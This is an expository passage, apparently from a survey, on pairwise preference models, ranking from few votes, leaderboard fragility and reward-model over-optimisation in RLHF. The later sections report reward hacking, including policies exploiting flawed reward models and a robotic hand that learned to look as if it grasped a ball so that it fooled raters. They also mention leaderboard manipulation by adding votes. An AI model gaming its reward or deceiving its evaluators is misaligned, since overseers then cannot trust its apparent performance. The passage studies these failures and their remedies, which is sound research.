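| Preference model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 56.40 | 69.69 |
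| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

On the larger model, Bradley-Terry and the best General Preference Model are practically tied, at 70.10 and 70.08. The hybrid's lead is also small, at 0.85 points. Removing its limit on the length of the lists raised the four-number version's score from 70.67 to 71.25, so design details matter about as much as the ability to represent cycles. The researchers highlight the section on prompts with several correct answers, where the larger hybrid scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry 73.53%, a gap equivalent to one extra success in 102.

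Zhang and colleagues had found larger gains on the original RewardBench, from 74.85% to 82.29% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 90.56% to 91.90% for one with 8 billion. These gains may have little to do with cycles, since a longer list of numbers also makes a model more flexible in other ways. Both benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find the better answer, which an ordinary score can express.

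The results of policy training are also mixed. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a policy trained with the 2-billion-parameter General Preference Model won 45.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and one trained with Bradley-Terry won 42.1%. But the General Preference Model policy's answers were about 17% longer, and after a correction for length it did worse, with 36.1% against 40.0%. Huang, Li and colleagues report 46.8% on Arena-Hard for a policy trained with the hybrid and 40.9% for one trained with Bradley-Terry. The hybrid policy also used a new training schedule that emphasised the ranking part at first, so the improvement can't be attributed to the preference model alone.

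### Selection that goes round in circles

In differential evolution, an offspring replaces its parent whenever the user prefers it. If three designs form the 7-to-3 cycle, C will usually replace A, B will usually replace C, and A will usually replace B. After these three replacements, each approved by the user, the program is back at A.

Tournament selection can do the same to a whole population, but more slowly. Suppose 50% of the designs are A, 30% are B and 20% are C, and the program repeatedly draws two at random and copies the winner. On average, the next generation will be 52% A, 26% B and 22% C. A spreads because it often meets B, but as A spreads, C more often meets an opponent it tends to beat. C takes over next, then B, then A again.

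When the three types are nearly balanced, a full cycle takes about 28 generations. The swings grow with each cycle until chance eliminates one type. Most human users stop after 10 or 20 generations, so they would see steady change and could easily mistake it for progress. Comparing the first generation with the last, as Miyazaki and colleagues did with their robots, might not reveal the problem, because the result depends on where in the cycle the search stopped.

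A policy trained on a fixed reward model can't circle in this way, because every improvement has to raise the same score. Nash learning and similar methods can, because the opponent changes as the policy does. In Zhang and colleagues' training method, the better a response does against the current policy's responses, the more likely each round makes it. Tournament selection works in almost the same way.

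Both Zhang and colleagues and Huang, Li and colleagues proved that their methods approach an equilibrium, with the gap remaining after *T* rounds roughly proportional to 1/√*T*. The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies so far, which a developer could use by picking a saved version at random for each answer. The latest policy may still be circling, and their experiments ran for only three rounds, which is too few to tell whether it is.

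A practical check for both policies and evolved designs is to compare the newest version with several saved earlier ones. If it beats the previous version but loses to one from a few rounds earlier, and more votes confirm both results, the search is probably going in a circle.

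## Ranking from few comparisons

Repeating questions, estimating reliability and checking for cycles all use votes, and many projects have few to spare. With too few votes, a Bradley-Terry fit may have no solution.

### When the scores are finite

Suppose A has won all ten votes against B. Under the model, the probability of this result is 62% if A's score is 3 points higher than B's, 94% if it is 5 points higher, and 99.95% if it is 10 points higher. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best.

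Fang and colleagues describe a 1957 theorem by L. R. Ford that gives the exact condition for finite scores. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group must have won at least one vote against the other. A single unbeaten item breaks this condition, because the group of all the other items has won no votes against it.

The rule can also fail when every item has both won and lost. In an example from Chen and colleagues, A and B have each beaten the other, and so have C and D. In the only other votes, A beat C and B beat D. If we raise the scores of A and B by the same amount and lower those of C and D by the same amount, the votes within each pair stay as probable as before and the votes between the pairs become more probable. The rule therefore pushes the two pairs' scores apart without limit.

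The usual fix is to add a prior. Crowd-BT, a method for estimating scores and rater reliability together, adds an imaginary item with a fixed score and gives every real item one win and one loss against it. A weight sets how much these imaginary votes count. In the ten-to-nil example, A leads by 2.76 with a weight of 1 and by 4.78 with a weight of 0.1. A comes first either way, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the weight.

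A prior is much less help when nobody has compared items in one group with items in another. Suppose A beat B by 7 votes to 3 and C beat D by 9 to 1, with no votes between the pairs. Without a prior, we could add any number to the scores of both A and B and fit the votes equally well. With the imaginary item at a score of 0 and a weight of 1, C scores 0.90, A 0.38, B −0.38 and D −0.90. The model then predicts that C would beat A 63% of the time, but only because the prior centres both pairs on 0. If professionals drew A and B and beginners drew C and D, the prediction is probably wrong, and thousands more votes within the pairs wouldn't correct it.

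An organiser who chooses the pairs can link 100 items with only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Linking *n* items with random pairs takes roughly ½*n* log *n* different pairs, or about 230 for 100 items and 3,450 for 1,000. Even then, an average of about one item has no votes, so it is safer to collect more. Fang and colleagues report theorems that guarantee accurate scores for every item, under suitable conditions, from a constant multiple of ½*n* log *n* pairs.

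### How precise is a score gap?

If one item beats another with probability *p*, each vote between them carries *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about their score gap. This is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 when one item wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99%. The information from separate votes adds up, and the typical chance error in the gap, called the standard error, is

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

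A hundred votes on an evenly matched pair give 25 units of Fisher information about the difference in scores, for a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred votes on a pair that splits 90–10 give only 9 units, for a standard error of 0.33.

It takes far fewer votes to tell which item ranks higher in a lopsided pair than in a close one, although those votes measure the gap between the two scores less precisely. For the gap to be twice its standard error, a pair that splits 90–10 needs about 9 votes, a 60–40 pair about 100, and a 51–49 pair about 10,000.

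When we compare two items only through others, the squares of the standard errors along the chain add. If the A–B and B–C score differences each have a standard error of 0.2, the A–C difference has a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.28. Precision therefore depends on both the number of votes and the shape of the comparison graph, the network of items and the comparisons that link them. The table shows four ways to spread 900 votes over ten equally good items.

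| Arrangement | Standard error, best-measured pairs | Standard error, worst-measured pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A chain, with 100 votes on each of nine links | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One item against each of the other nine, 100 votes each | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Two groups of five, with 44 votes on each pair inside a group and 20 on a single link between them | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| All 45 pairs, 20 votes each | 0.20 | 0.20 |

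In the last row, the 20 direct votes on a pair would alone give a standard error of 0.45. Indirect comparisons through the other eight items reduce it to 0.20. The calculation works like electrical resistance, where resistances add along a wire and parallel wires lower the total. Two groups joined by a single link give large standard errors because every comparison between them has to pass through that link.

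Comparing all pairs equally works less well when the items differ widely. Suppose ten items are each one point apart. If the best faces the worst 100 times, it has a 99% chance of winning every vote, in which case there is no finite estimate of the gap. If we spread the same 100 votes over the nine pairs of neighbours, we can estimate the gap of 9 with a standard error of about 2. A good design therefore compares mostly items of similar quality and links them through several chains of comparisons. But nobody knows which items are similar until some votes have come in.

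### Choosing the next pair and rater

Crowd-BT can choose its questions as the votes arrive. It describes each score by a bell curve, which is wide when the score is uncertain, and keeps a similar range of plausible values for each rater's reliability. It then repeats three steps:

1. For every possible pair and rater, the program works out how much each of the two possible answers would change its estimates. It averages the two changes according to how likely each answer is.
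2. It asks the question with the largest expected change.
3. It updates the two scores and the rater's reliability, without refitting everything else.

The change in step 1 has three parts:

value of a question = change for item *i* + change for item *j* + *γ* × change for the rater

The number *γ* sets how much effort goes into testing raters. In simulations with *γ* = 0, the program does well at first but then gets worse because it gives many pairs to bad raters. With *γ* = 30, it uses the first few hundred votes mostly to find out who is reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest 5 for a small budget and 10 for a larger one, or starting with a high *γ* and halving it after each quarter of the budget.

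They tested the rule on their 12,728 votes about reading difficulty. The best result using all the votes was 68.4% of pairs in the right order. The table shows how many votes each selection method needed to reach a given share of that accuracy.

| Share of best accuracy | Random choice | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 5 | *γ* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,150 | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| 95% | 5,350 | 700 | 850 | 2,450 |
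| 98% | 7,250 | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that 400 votes, about 3% of the total, gave 90% of the best accuracy. This makes the method look better than it is. Random choice needed only 17% of the votes to reach the same accuracy, so choosing well reduced the number needed about fivefold. That accuracy also meant ordering only 61.6% of pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The last row is more impressive, because *γ* = 5 still saved four fifths of the votes at a level close to the best.

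Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, choose the question that most increases the expected share of correctly ordered pairs, because a question can change the estimates a lot without improving the ranking. The ideal plan would look ahead to the end of the budget, but they could compute it only for lists of up to four items, so their program looks one vote ahead. For each pair and rater, it updates the estimates under each possible answer and calculates the expected share of correctly ordered pairs.

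In simulations with perfectly reliable raters, this method beat random choice and the other methods at every number of votes tested. With ten items, it ordered more than 70% of pairs correctly after 20 votes. The program concentrated on close pairs, asking about some neighbours in the ranking ten times as often as about distant items. Choosing pairs this way also greatly improved rank centrality, a different scoring method based on a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from which pairs the program asks about, not from how it calculates scores.

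Chen, Jiao and Lin's method also did better than Crowd-BT, which did worse than even random choice in a simulation with 100 items and 50 raters of varying reliability. But the comparison is unfair, because they ran Crowd-BT with *γ* = 1, below the 5 to 10 that its inventors had found to work well. On 7,898 votes from the reading project, their method was better mainly at small budgets, and Crowd-BT eventually caught up.

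These methods are awkward to use with a live crowd because choosing each question is slow and the chosen rater has to be available. With 100 items and 50 raters, Chen, Jiao and Lin needed 41 seconds to choose one question, or more than 11 hours for 1,000 votes. They suggest sending out a batch of the highest-valued questions at once, which saves time, but several of them may provide the same information.

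### A public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking of language models based on a large number of votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model, counting each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss. It rescales the scores to look like chess ratings and shifts them so that a reference model, Mixtral-8x7B, always has 1,114. It also refits the Bradley-Terry model to random redraws of the votes to get a range for each score. The published ranking is based on these ranges, and language models can share a place in it.

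Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the top of the ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check. The method can miss ways to change the ranking, but every change it reports is real.

Removing two votes from an older set of 57,477 changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those votes, the second-placed version had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

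These numbers mostly show that the top two models were practically tied. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes with 0.2 units of information each, or 1,000 units in total. The standard error of its score is then about 0.03. A loss to a far weaker model pulls the score down with almost the maximum strength of 1, so removing that loss raises the score by about 1/1,000, or 0.001. If removing two such votes changes the leader, the two models were only about 0.002 apart. Moving the score by one standard error would take about 32 such removals.

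The results for other data sets fit this explanation:

| Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language model as judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
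| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top rank in basketball is almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though basketball has no careless voters. Huang, Shen and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole reason, since the version with a language model as judge is also fairly robust. MT-bench includes only six models, so wider gaps between their scores may explain much of the difference. The researchers found that rankings are more fragile when the scores are closer.

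Breaking such a tie takes many more votes. If one model beats another 50.5% of the time, the gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 40,000 direct votes, and few users would notice the difference. Letting models share a place is more sensible, though it doesn't remove the problem completely. In some data sets, dropping a small share of votes also meant that a model no longer held first place alone in the ranking based on ranges.

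Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an attack in which adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends their method to study fragile rankings and such attacks together.

### Sparing a tired user

In interactive evolution, one person's patience often limits the number of comparisons. Suppose a user is willing to make 160 comparisons and the population has 16 designs. Comparing every pair would use 120 of them in one generation. Comparing each offspring only with its parent, as in Takagi and Pallez's method, takes 16 comparisons per generation, which allows ten generations.

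A smaller population makes the comparison budget go further, but it holds fewer variants, and chance can remove good ones. Under tournament selection with 16 designs, a mid-ranked design has a 36% chance of leaving no offspring. The chance is about the same with eight designs, but there are fewer others that might carry the same genes.

Inferred fitness is another way to save votes. The user judges some of the designs, and the program estimates the quality of the rest from their genetic similarity to the judged ones. If the program can fill in half the judgements, the 160 comparisons last for 20 generations instead of 10. Alternatively, the program can breed many more offspring than the user will see and show only the most promising.

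Rough estimates are acceptable because the user soon sees the results and can reject them. But the estimates are likely to get worse as the population moves away from the designs the user has judged, so the program has to keep asking the user for new judgments. It can also waste votes if it shows only designs it predicts the user will like, since it then learns little about the rest.

### Sharing votes through features

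A reward model can work with only one comparison per response, because it scores all responses using the same features, so a vote on one response also informs the scores of others. The choice of comparisons still matters, because the votes have to determine the weight of each feature.

The earlier model has one feature for a correct answer and one for a long answer. Suppose raters cast 100 votes, all close to even. If every vote compares a long correct answer with a short wrong one, we can estimate the sum of the two weights but not either weight separately. If 10 of the votes instead compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one, each weight has a standard error of 0.33. With 50 votes of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.20.

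A program could use this to choose the next comparison, much as Crowd-BT does. In the 90–10 case, the standard error of the predicted gap is 0.21 between a long correct answer and a short wrong one, and 0.63 between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The second comparison is therefore the better one to ask about. This calculation is much harder for real reward models, because they have thousands of features and the layers that compute those features often change during training.

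Pukdee and colleagues studied which data make a reward model accurate, and identified two factors. One is the margin, the size of the true score gap between two responses. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. To define it, they take any two scoring functions *f* and *g* that the network could learn and calculate

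(average squared difference between the gaps *f* and *g* give to training pairs) / (variance of *f* − *g* over test responses to the same prompt)

Connectivity, *λ*, is the smallest value this ratio can take. If *λ* is close to zero, two functions can agree almost perfectly on the training comparisons and still rank the test responses differently. For a plain table of scores, *λ* is a standard measure of how well connected the comparison graph is. With ten items, comparing all pairs equally often gives about 20 times the connectivity of a chain. In the two-feature example, the even mix has five times the connectivity of the 90–10 mix if the test responses vary equally and independently in both features.

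Pukdee and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

(share of pairs with a true gap of at least *k*) − *D* × *C* / (*k*²*λ*)

for any positive *k*. Here *D* is a constant, and *C* grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of comparisons. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, 70% have a gap of at least 1, and *DC*/*λ* is 0.05. The first threshold guarantees 90% − 20% = 70% accuracy and the second 70% − 5% = 65%, so the better guarantee is 70%. Halving the connectivity lowers the two figures to 50% and 60%. Since *C* typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, it would take about four times as many comparisons to make up for this.

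The proof assumes that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can express the true scores. It also doesn't give a usable value for *D*, so a developer can't use the formula to work out how many votes to buy. The formula is more useful as a guide to which comparisons to collect.

### Does better coverage help in practice?

Pukdee and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data with 16 items and known true scores. When they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps, the model became much more accurate with few comparisons. The improvement was largest for the closest pairs and shrank as the data grew. Developers can't space out the true quality of real responses, and Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to increase margins in practice.

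The choice of rejected responses is easier to control. Pukdee and colleagues varied their true scores from very low to very high, and both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. A model may therefore learn little about the differences between good responses from a data set in which every rejected response is terrible, even if raters find the votes easy.

They then had a program choose the rejected responses to make connectivity as high as possible. This improved accuracy when the true gaps were large, but not when they were small, because the votes were then too noisy for higher connectivity to compensate. The program also needed the true scores, which are what a reward model has to learn, so developers can't yet use this method to choose their next comparisons.

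The last experiment used real preference data. Pukdee and colleagues took 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model. They tested all four reward models on responses from one of these data sets, UltraFeedback, and used another reward model's judgments as the right answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
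|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, which probably explains why the first two have low connectivity to the test. SHP has the smallest margins but covers the test better than those two, and its model beat both of their models. UltraFeedback has large margins and high connectivity, and its model did best.

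This supports the theory only loosely. Four data sets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF even though it had about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data.

The experiment does show that equal numbers of votes can provide very different amounts of information. Sharing information through features works when new responses differ in ways that raters have already judged. If the training comparisons never vary some feature, such as whether a program runs, they can't determine its weight, and more votes of the same kind won't help. The network will still score responses whose quality depends on this feature, just as a prior produced scores for two groups of drawings that nobody had compared with each other. Policy training makes such cases more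 likely because it can produce responses unlike any that the raters saw.

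## What happens when the scores are optimised

Errors in a table of scores do little harm while people only read the table. They matter more once a program picks the highest-scoring item, because an item can reach the top by being good or by being overrated.

### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and each score contains an independent error that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 16 errors averages 1.77, so the winning score is too high by that much on average. With 100 candidates it is too high by 2.51, and with 1,000 by 3.24. If the scores are in Bradley-Terry units, a candidate with a lead of 1.77 over an average candidate is predicted to get 85% of the votes against it, but this winner would get 50% because the candidates are equally good.

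Real candidates do differ, so picking the top score usually still helps. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the top score out of 100 is about 3.55 above average. Half of this lead is real and half is error, so the winner is about 1.77 better than average. With perfect scores, the winner would be about 2.51 better than average.

The top item in a published ranking is probably overrated too, but reading the ranking doesn't create new items, whereas breeding from the top drawing or training a policy to write more responses like the top one does. Whether the overestimate then grows depends on how the new items are judged.

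### Fresh votes and a frozen model

In interactive evolution, people judge every generation. A drawing that wins because of a careless click passes on its genes, but its offspring are judged in new votes with new errors. If they are no better than the other drawings, they win no more often. A preference that voters share, such as a liking for dark drawings, can still build up over generations.

People can also notice when a search starts producing strange results. In *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018), 16 volunteers bred images to match a picture of a shoe and then a face. A network generated each image from a list of 20 numbers, and the volunteers picked from 20 images per generation for at least ten generations. The images developed more flaws the longer a search went on. Bontrager and colleagues think this happened because mutation and mixing pushed the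 numbers away from those the network had trained on. But the volunteers could see the flaws and choose other images. They sometimes lost their best image to random changes, which saving a copy would prevent.

In standard RLHF, developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it. Suppose longer answers were usually better among the responses that raters compared, so the reward model learned to reward length. Each update then makes the policy's answers longer, because longer answers score higher. Eventually the extra length stops helping, but no rater sees these answers and the reward model keeps rewarding them. This error is the same at every step, so it doesn't average out as raters' careless clicks do.

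### DarwinTunes

Fresh judgements don't guarantee continued progress, though. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) describes DarwinTunes, an experiment in which 6,931 listeners steered a population of short pieces of music through 2,513 generations. The music improved quickly at first and then stopped improving, although people were still judging it.

The population always held 100 loops, each eight seconds long. According to Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012), the program built them from artificial sounds, because a listener who hates accordions might mark down a good tune played on one. Every loop had four bars of four beats and used the ordinary Western 12-tone scale. One generation went as follows:

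1. Listeners rated 20 loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it".
2. The program kept the ten with the highest ratings and paired them at random.
3. It mixed the genes of each pair and added random mutations, to make 20 new loops in all.
4. The new loops replaced all 20 that the listeners had rated, including the parents.

Listeners gave 85,533 ratings to 50,480 loops, about 34 per generation and 1.7 per loop. With so few ratings, a loop's place in the top ten must often have depended on who happened to hear it.

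Ratings given during the experiment are a poor measure of progress because listeners may become more demanding as the music gets better. The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which volunteers rated loops from different generations without knowing which generation each loop came from. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012) reports that the volunteers consistently preferred the more evolved music. The loops' appeal rose rapidly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

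The loops seem to have had room for improvement when their ratings stopped changing. The researchers measured how clear each loop's chords were and how complex its rhythm was. Loops with clearer chords and more complex rhythms tended to get higher ratings, and both qualities stopped changing at about the same time as the ratings. The researchers estimated which combination listeners would like best and found that the loops hadn't reached it, though this estimate covers only two qualities of the music.

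MacCallum and colleagues then used the Price equation, which splits evolutionary change into an effect of selection and an effect of inheritance. When all parents have equally many offspring, it becomes

change in average appeal = (parents' average − average of all rated loops) + (offspring's average − parents' average)

Suppose the chosen parents are 0.5 points better than the rated loops as a whole, and their offspring are 0.3 points worse than the parents. The music then improves by 0.2 points per generation. If the offspring become 0.5 points worse than their parents, progress stops, even though the listeners are choosing just as well as before.

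MacCallum and colleagues concluded that the scores plateaued mainly because new loops had become too different from their parents to keep what listeners liked. One likely reason is that mixing two loops broke up notes and rhythms that worked well together. Another is that a random mutation easily spoils good music. More ratings per loop might have raised the plateau by helping the program pick better parents, but they wouldn't have made the offspring more like their parents. The researchers planned to try other rates of mutation and mixing. Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that such a program "can only evolve so far", partly because it works with such short pieces.

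Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, objected that the DarwinTunes results depended on random changes. People who pass on a tune or a language change it in ways that suit them, and in some experiments artificial languages developed features of real ones without any selection. The objection concerns human culture, but it also matters when comparing DarwinTunes with RLHF, because each update in policy training is calculated to raise the score rather than made at random. A policy is therefore less likely than the DarwinTunes loops to get stuck for the same reasons, and more likely to keep following a wrong score.

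### Higher scores, worse answers

Over-optimisation means raising a learned score so far that the quality it stands for levels off or falls. It is expensive to measure because people have to judge responses throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

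The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the starting policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. They wrote *d* for its square root. For best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* responses, they found

gain in gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

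and for reinforcement learning,

gain in gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, the gain is 0.99 with 16 responses, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400, and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

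Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better. The gold score still peaked at nearly the same distance for both.

Random error alone can't easily explain the fall. If errors follow the same bell curve for every response, higher-scoring responses are always better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data, for which the reward model's score may have little to do with quality.

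Rare scoring mistakes can make quality rise and then fall as more responses are sampled. Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 gets an enormous score whatever its quality. If quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an average quality of 1.74, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.27. With 1,000 responses the average falls to 1.19, because 63% of the time at least one of them has a mistaken score. With 10,000 at least one almost always does, and the average is close to zero.

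Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in quality. Correcting for response length didn't remove the problem.

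### How much optimisation can the votes support?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. It proves that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

*σ*√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of quality among responses, *K* is the KL divergence from the starting policy, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt.

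*M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the prompt. In the model, the votes contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve is at most *σ*√(2 log *N*) above average, which grows very slowly with *N*. This is also why the winner of 100 equal candidates was only slightly more overrated than the winner of 16.

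With 100,000 comparisons and *p* equal to 0.001, the logarithm is 5.3 and the limit is 3.26*σ*. Moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of 5.3 can't raise this limit. A million comparisons would raise it only to 3.90*σ*. The paper therefore recommends letting the policy move further as comparisons accumulate, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each reward model could reach by picking from up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, while one based on √*M* explained 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%. According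 to the fitted curve, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would add less than a tenth of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000.

This is strong evidence that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. In the theory, a vote on one response provides no information about another, but the experiment tested the reward models on new prompts, where they could succeed only by generalising. The researchers also used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts. The experiment did not use human votes or full policy training.

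### Penalising distance from the start

The usual remedy is the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. As Liu and colleagues describe it, training maximises

average score − *τ* × KL divergence from the starting policy

where *τ* sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

1. Take the probability that the starting policy gives to each response.
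2. Multiply it by exp(score/*τ*).
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a policy can give a good answer, a plain answer or a faulty one that the reward model overrates. Their scores are 1, 0 and 4, and their true qualities are 1, 0 and −2.

| Penalty strength *τ* | Good | Plain | Faulty | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
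| 2 | 62% | 37.5% | 0.6% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 2.9% | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 7% | 42% | 2.18 | −0.32 |

A strong penalty keeps the faulty answer rare because it was rare to begin with, but it also limits how far the policy can shift towards the good answer. As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, but quality peaks and then collapses.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Policies trained with and without it had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from moving too far but can't make a bad reward model more useful.

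Applying the penalty requires no new votes. But developers still have to find out where quality peaks, and they can't do that from the reward model's score. If they ask people to compare saved versions of the policy, they need about 2,500 votes to distinguish a 52% win rate from an even split.

### Using several reward models

Another approach is to train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust responses on which they disagree:

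1. Train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights.
2. Have each one score every response that the policy writes.
3. Use the lowest score as the reward, or the average minus an amount that grows with the disagreement.

If three models give one response scores of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and another −1, 4 and 5, the second response has the higher average. Choosing by lowest score would select the first, which is safer if the 4 and 5 are mistakes.

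Even a plain average reduces the winner's overestimate. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error, so the top scorer among 16 equally good candidates is overrated by 0.88 instead of 1.77. But models trained on the same votes tend to make the same mistakes. If half of each model's error variance is shared, four models reduce the overestimate only to 1.40, and adding more models can't bring it below 1.25.

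If raters never saw the kind of answer that the policy now writes, all the models in an ensemble may overrate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a study by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), according to whose title ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", another name for exploiting a flawed reward. It also cites a proof that cautious scores can succeed where ordinary best-fit scores fail, provided the comparisons cover the right responses. Ensembles need more computing but no extra human judgements.

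### Asking people again

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model, but only for a limited distance.
2. Have the new policy write pairs of responses, and ask raters to compare them.
3. Refit the reward model with these comparisons included.
4. Continue training the policy from where it stopped, and repeat.

Of the three remedies, only this one reproduces what interactive evolution does by design. If the policy starts writing tediously long answers, raters can vote against them, and the next reward model can learn that length no longer helps. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned in a similar way in 2017.

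Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, each round gains (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

*d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*)

The extra gain is *βd* log *k*. If *α* is 1, *β* is 0.4 and *d* is 10, one round gains 0.79, two gain 3.56 and four gain 6.33. The gain from one round peaks at 1.79, at a distance of about 4.5, so a distance of 10 is well past the peak.

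These numbers are probably too optimistic. The formula predicts unlimited gains as rounds are added, so it must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also assumed *α* and *β* stay the same in every round, and they didn't test the estimate. The theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the responses' quality.

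New votes also can't correct a mistake that raters keep making. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A rater fooled by the first version will probably be fooled by the next.

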